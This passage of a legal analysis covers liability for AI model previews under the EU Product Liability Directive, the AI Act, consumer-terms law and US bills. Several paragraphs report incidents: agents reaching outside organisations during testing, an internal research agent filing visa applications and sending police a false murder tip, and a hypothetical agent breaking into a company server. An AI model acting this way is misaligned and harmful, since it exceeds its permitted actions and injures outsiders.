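The new right comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. Each member state must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new, so the EU corrected it in May 2026. A preview launched in November stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2027.

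The Directive's definition of a product includes software, while US courts have not settled whether hosted models are products. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The same recital covers software used over the internet but excludes mere information. A model that drives a robot arm into someone clearly counts as software. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a drug, the developer could argue that information caused the harm.

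The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. If the claim is plausible, the claimant can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court will presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows it is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

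Under the Directive, unlike under the Florida rule in the Tesla case, a third party's conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Tesla would therefore have owed the victims their full compensation instead of 33% of it, and could then have tried to recover part of the money from others.

#### What Article 15 forbids

Article 15 of the Directive prevents a contract from limiting or excluding liability under the Directive "in relation to the injured person". An as-is clause, a $1,000 liability cap and a signed waiver therefore have no effect on such a claim by the injured person.

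Companies can still agree on who bears the final cost. If a developer compensates an injured patient, Article 15 does not stop the developer from recovering the money from a security firm under an indemnity. The Directive also supports one kind of waiver between companies. A robot maker that builds a small software company's product into its robot can agree not to seek reimbursement from that company if the software injures someone, though the injured person can still sue both companies.

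#### Losses the Directive does not cover

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses.

| Loss caused by a defective preview | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A volunteer's broken arm | Yes |
| Psychological harm that doctors recognise | Yes |
| Family photos deleted from a home computer | Yes |
| A ruined laptop that its owner used for both work and leisure | Yes |
| Customer records deleted from a company's server | No |
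| A wholesaler's lost sales | No |
| A publisher's bill for copyright infringement | No |

The Directive covers property unless the owner used it exclusively for work, but it covers data only if the owner did not use the data for work. If a preview model destroys a laptop that a freelancer also uses personally, the freelancer may therefore recover the cost of the laptop but not of the client files on it.

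The Directive leaves preview clauses largely intact because most of the losses they allocate are business losses. It matters much more for household robots, health tools and consumer chatbots than for coding tools.

#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A developer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is directly relevant to uncharacterised risks, but a risk that nobody has measured may still have been discoverable.

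Suppose a developer launches a preview of a model that controls a kitchen robot, and the model sometimes ignores a stop command when two people speak at once. The defence may succeed if no known method could have revealed the fault, but it fails if an existing simulation would have revealed it, even if the developer never ran that simulation.

The defence is harder to use for a hosted model because, under the Directive, it also depends on what people could discover while the manufacturer still controlled the product. If a university publishes a test in April that exposes the fault, and the robot burns someone in June, the developer will struggle to show that the fault was undiscoverable, because it could have run the test and repaired or withdrawn the model in May.

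Some countries do not allow the defence at all. Finland and Luxembourg rejected it under the 1985 directive, and member states that want to keep such rules must notify the European Commission by 9 December. A country could also deny the defence for a new category of products, such as AI-controlled home robots, if it shows that doing so is proportionate and serves the public interest. It must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

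#### Does a preview count as placed on the market?

A free preview normally counts as placing a model on the market. The Directive defines making a product available as "any supply" for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. It sets no minimum number of users, so giving a model to 25 vetted organisations could be enough. If a company has not placed a product on the market, the product's first commercial use in the EU can count as putting it into service instead.

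The answer is less certain for a prototype that a company lends to ten volunteers. The company could cite *O'Byrne v Sanofi Pasteur* (2006), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a product enters circulation when it reaches a marketing process in the form offered to the public. An unfinished prototype has arguably not reached that stage. The volunteers could cite *Veedfald* (2001), in which a hospital used a defective fluid it had made to flush a donor kidney. The court held that the old directive applied even though the hospital had never sold the fluid and the patient had paid nothing. Both cases interpreted the 1985 wording. The new wording seems to favour the volunteers because it expressly covers free use and has no exception for prototypes.

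### Testing under the EU's AI Act

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts research, testing and development done before a company places an AI system or model on the market or puts it into service. A developer can therefore attack a simulated network in its own laboratory without meeting the Act's requirements. Offering a preview to customers is different, because the Act counts even free commercial supply as making a product available.

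The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets separate rules for testing certain high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, outside a laboratory before launch. The company must submit a plan to a national authority and finish within six months, which can be extended once by another six months. Except in some law enforcement tests, participants must give informed consent. They must be told the purpose and expected length of the test, and how to ask the company to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

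Informed consent lets the company run the test but does not waive the participant's legal claims. Article 60 keeps the company liable under EU and national law for damage it causes during the test. For example, a job applicant who agrees to be assessed by an experimental tool keeps any right they have to compensation for discrimination.

The Act scheduled these testing rules to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The testing rules and the requirements on finished systems can start on different dates, so companies planning a test should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

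The rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, follow a different timetable. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), they have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. About three weeks later, it began asking developers, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, how they comply. The Commission can fine developers, but the fines do not compensate people harmed by a model.

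#### Harm during internal tests

An agent can also harm outsiders before its developer has given anyone access. Jahangir reported that the Commission was looking into incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had reportedly reached outside organisations during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Several members of the European Parliament disagreed, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss.

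The critics have a reasonable point about compensation. Suppose an American developer tests an agent in San Francisco, and the agent breaks into a German company's server. The developer could argue that it never placed the agent on the EU market or put it into service there. Even if a court rejected that argument, the German company would have to sue under national law, because only natural persons can claim under the Product Liability Directive.

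The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such lawsuits easier by helping people prove claims based on a developer's fault, but the Commission withdrew it. Benifei is among those who want new legislation to fill the gap.

### Unfair terms in consumer contracts

European consumer law can invalidate a liability term even when the claim does not involve a defective product. Pandit and colleagues explain that under the EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term is unfair if it breaches good faith and causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights, to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude or limit a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury.

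In Germany, section 309 of the Civil Code bars standard terms from excluding liability for negligent injury to life, body or health, or for other harm caused by gross negligence. In the UK, section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars a business from using a consumer contract or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Under the same section, agreeing to such a term does not by itself mean that the consumer voluntarily accepted the risk.

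EU law also limits as-is clauses. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a consumer who pays, or in many cases provides personal data instead, is entitled to the quality people can reasonably expect. A developer can offer less only if it tells the consumer which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A general statement that the preview comes as is would not meet that test, but a specific warning with its own tick box might, such as "This preview may delete files when it runs out of memory".

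Pandit and colleagues concluded that the terms of the six chatbots they studied were potentially unfair, though their conclusion is not a legal ruling. They also criticise the common practice of qualifying disclaimers with phrases such as "to the extent permitted by law". Of the five providers that used explicit as-is disclaimers, only DeepSeek did not state that the disclaimer was subject to applicable law. Such phrases help a company defend its clause, but consumers still cannot tell which parts of it apply and may give up valid claims as a result.

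### What remains open between businesses

European companies have much less protection, because the consumer rules do not apply to them. Irish law generally governs their contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 limits unfair terms between businesses. A business can never exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other negligent losses only if the term is reasonable. A London company that lost £500,000 might argue that a $1,000 cap is unreasonable. But the Act may not apply, because it generally doesn't cover a contract governed by foreign law unless that law was chosen mainly to avoid the Act. If accused of avoiding it, OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that they use Irish law for customers throughout Europe.

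German courts also review standard terms between businesses, often using the consumer rules as a guide. The choice of Irish law creates the same difficulty in Germany.

The EU's newer Data Act applies directly to businesses. It bars a company from imposing a term on another business that excludes the company's liability for breaching data obligations intentionally or through gross negligence. This could help a customer if a developer recklessly leaked its stored prompts, but it would not help if a preview model ruined the customer's ordering software, because that loss does not come from a breach of a data obligation.

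### What US regulators have done

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its best-known AI cases concern exaggerated promises. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In September of that year, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI tools to hospitals and had advertised a very low rate of serious errors. The company agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy and risks.

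Neither case concerned early access or decided whether a liability clause was valid, but both are relevant to previews because a developer cannot safely advertise one thing and disclaim it in the small print. If a company tells hospitals that a preview almost never makes mistakes, an as-is clause may limit what a hospital can recover, but a regulator can still challenge the advertisement. State officials can also challenge a term itself, as New York did when it sued Network Associates over a term that banned reviews.

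Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This matters for unpredictable models. The statute does not address waivers, and the victim must still prove the rest of the case.

The White House has also intervened after accidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an internal research agent had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn reported that the White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose known incidents of this kind immediately and help affected organisations repair any damage. He called it the closest the administration had come to imposing a mandatory rule on AI developers. The repair requirement could benefit outsiders who have no contract with the developer, though it is much less dependable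 than a right to sue. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House also gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If a developer ignored a danger identified in an audit, the audit could later become evidence of negligence.

### The AI LEAD Act's ban on waivers

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would deal directly with liability terms. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects.

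Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act would make contract language unenforceable if it "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability" for harm from an AI system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* confirms that this would cover contracts with businesses as well as consumers. The bill calls a business that uses an AI system a "deployer", a term that would include a security firm in a vetted access programme.

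The bill's word "unreasonably" applies to limits on liability but not to waivers. A volunteer's promise never to sue would therefore be unenforceable however clearly the developer explained it, while a court could enforce a liability cap it found reasonable. The bill does not define a reasonable cap, so a court might accept one equal to the customer's annual fees of $240,000 but reject Anthropic's $1,000 cap for the same customer. The ban on excluding a forum could also invalidate the clauses that send customers to private arbitration. More disputes would then reach public courts, where outsiders could learn how judges treat these terms.

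Businesses might benefit less than section 201 suggests. The bill counts financial injury as harm, but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only government lawyers, individuals and groups of individuals. A wholesaler organised as a company might have to sue under state law instead. It could still use section 201 to challenge the cap, because that section also protects rights under state law.

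The bill does not specifically ban indemnities. OpenAI could argue that its addendum for cyber users takes no rights away from a hospital that sues OpenAI, because the addendum only requires the security firm to reimburse OpenAI afterwards. The bill would add a risk for early users of a start-up's model. If the developer is insolvent, a court may hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer, and the deployer's right to reimbursement from the developer would be worth little.

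The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Some terms customers have already accepted could therefore become unenforceable in those lawsuits.

The AI LEAD Act has progressed slowly. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill's last action as its referral to committee, on the day it was introduced. More senators cosponsored the bill in March 2026, but PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as introduced at the end of August. If the bill has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

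### Bills that would protect developers or help outsiders

The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors that arise when licensed professionals use their products. As introduced, the bill would override state claims covered by this immunity but keep claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. According to PYMNTS, a developer would have to publish a model's key design specifications and a model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits.

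This protection suits finished products better than early access. A developer that gives a secret prototype to five hospitals may not want to publish its design, which it would have to do to claim the immunity. The bill would not cover most security testers, because they generally do not need a professional licence.

Other proposals would protect developers by limiting state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. Whether such a law would affect a lawsuit over a waiver depends on its exact wording, since most rules on waivers come from general contract and injury law rather than AI statutes. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) similarly reports that a discussion draft called the Trump America AI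 Act would override some state AI rules but may leave general state consumer protection law largely in place.

By the autumn, more of the new proposals favoured people harmed by AI. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley announced a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described this position as at odds with much of his party. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

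| Proposal | Main effect on liability | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Bans waivers and unreasonable limits on liability | Introduced in September 2025; in committee |
| RISE Act | Protects developers when licensed professionals use their products | Introduced in June 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Creates a duty to prevent foreseeable harm; overrides some state AI rules | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
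| Great American AI Act | Blocks state laws on AI development for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

The CLAIM and SAFE proposals would mainly help people who never accepted any terms. Their main obstacle is proving that a developer was at fault, and a ban on waivers like the AI LEAD Act's would not remove it.

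### The same injury in California, Germany and England

Suppose that in February 2027 an American developer offers consumers a free preview of software that controls a kitchen robot they already own. An adult volunteer accepts a clear clause that provides the software "as is," waives all negligence claims, and caps the developer's liability at $1,000. A defect in the software makes the robot tip boiling water over the volunteer, whose medical costs and lost wages total $100,000.

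The table shows what the volunteer would probably recover from the developer, assuming the volunteer did nothing wrong, local law applies, and Germany has put the new Directive into national law.

| What the evidence shows | California | Germany | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer was grossly negligent | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The developer was careless | $100,000 if the software is a product; otherwise probably nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 |
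| The developer took reasonable care, but an existing test could have revealed the defect | $100,000 if the software is a product; otherwise nothing | $100,000 | Probably nothing |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | Uncertain even if the software is a product | Nothing | Nothing |

In California, the waiver would probably defeat a claim for ordinary negligence but not a product liability claim for injury, so the result depends largely on whether a court treats the software as a product.

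The German volunteer can claim under the Directive, so the waiver and the cap have no effect, and the developer can be liable even if it took care. The main risk to the claim is that the developer could argue the defect was undiscoverable, a defence Germany has long allowed for most products.

The English volunteer can sue for negligence because section 65 removes the waiver, but must prove that the developer was careless. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes strict product liability in England, but only for goods. Software supplied without hardware probably does not count as goods. The volunteer would have a much better claim in the third row if the developer had supplied the robot with the software already installed.

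The German result also depends on the launch date. If the developer had launched the preview on 1 December 2026, the old rules would apply, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover standalone software. The German volunteer might then have to prove that the developer was careless, as the English volunteer must.
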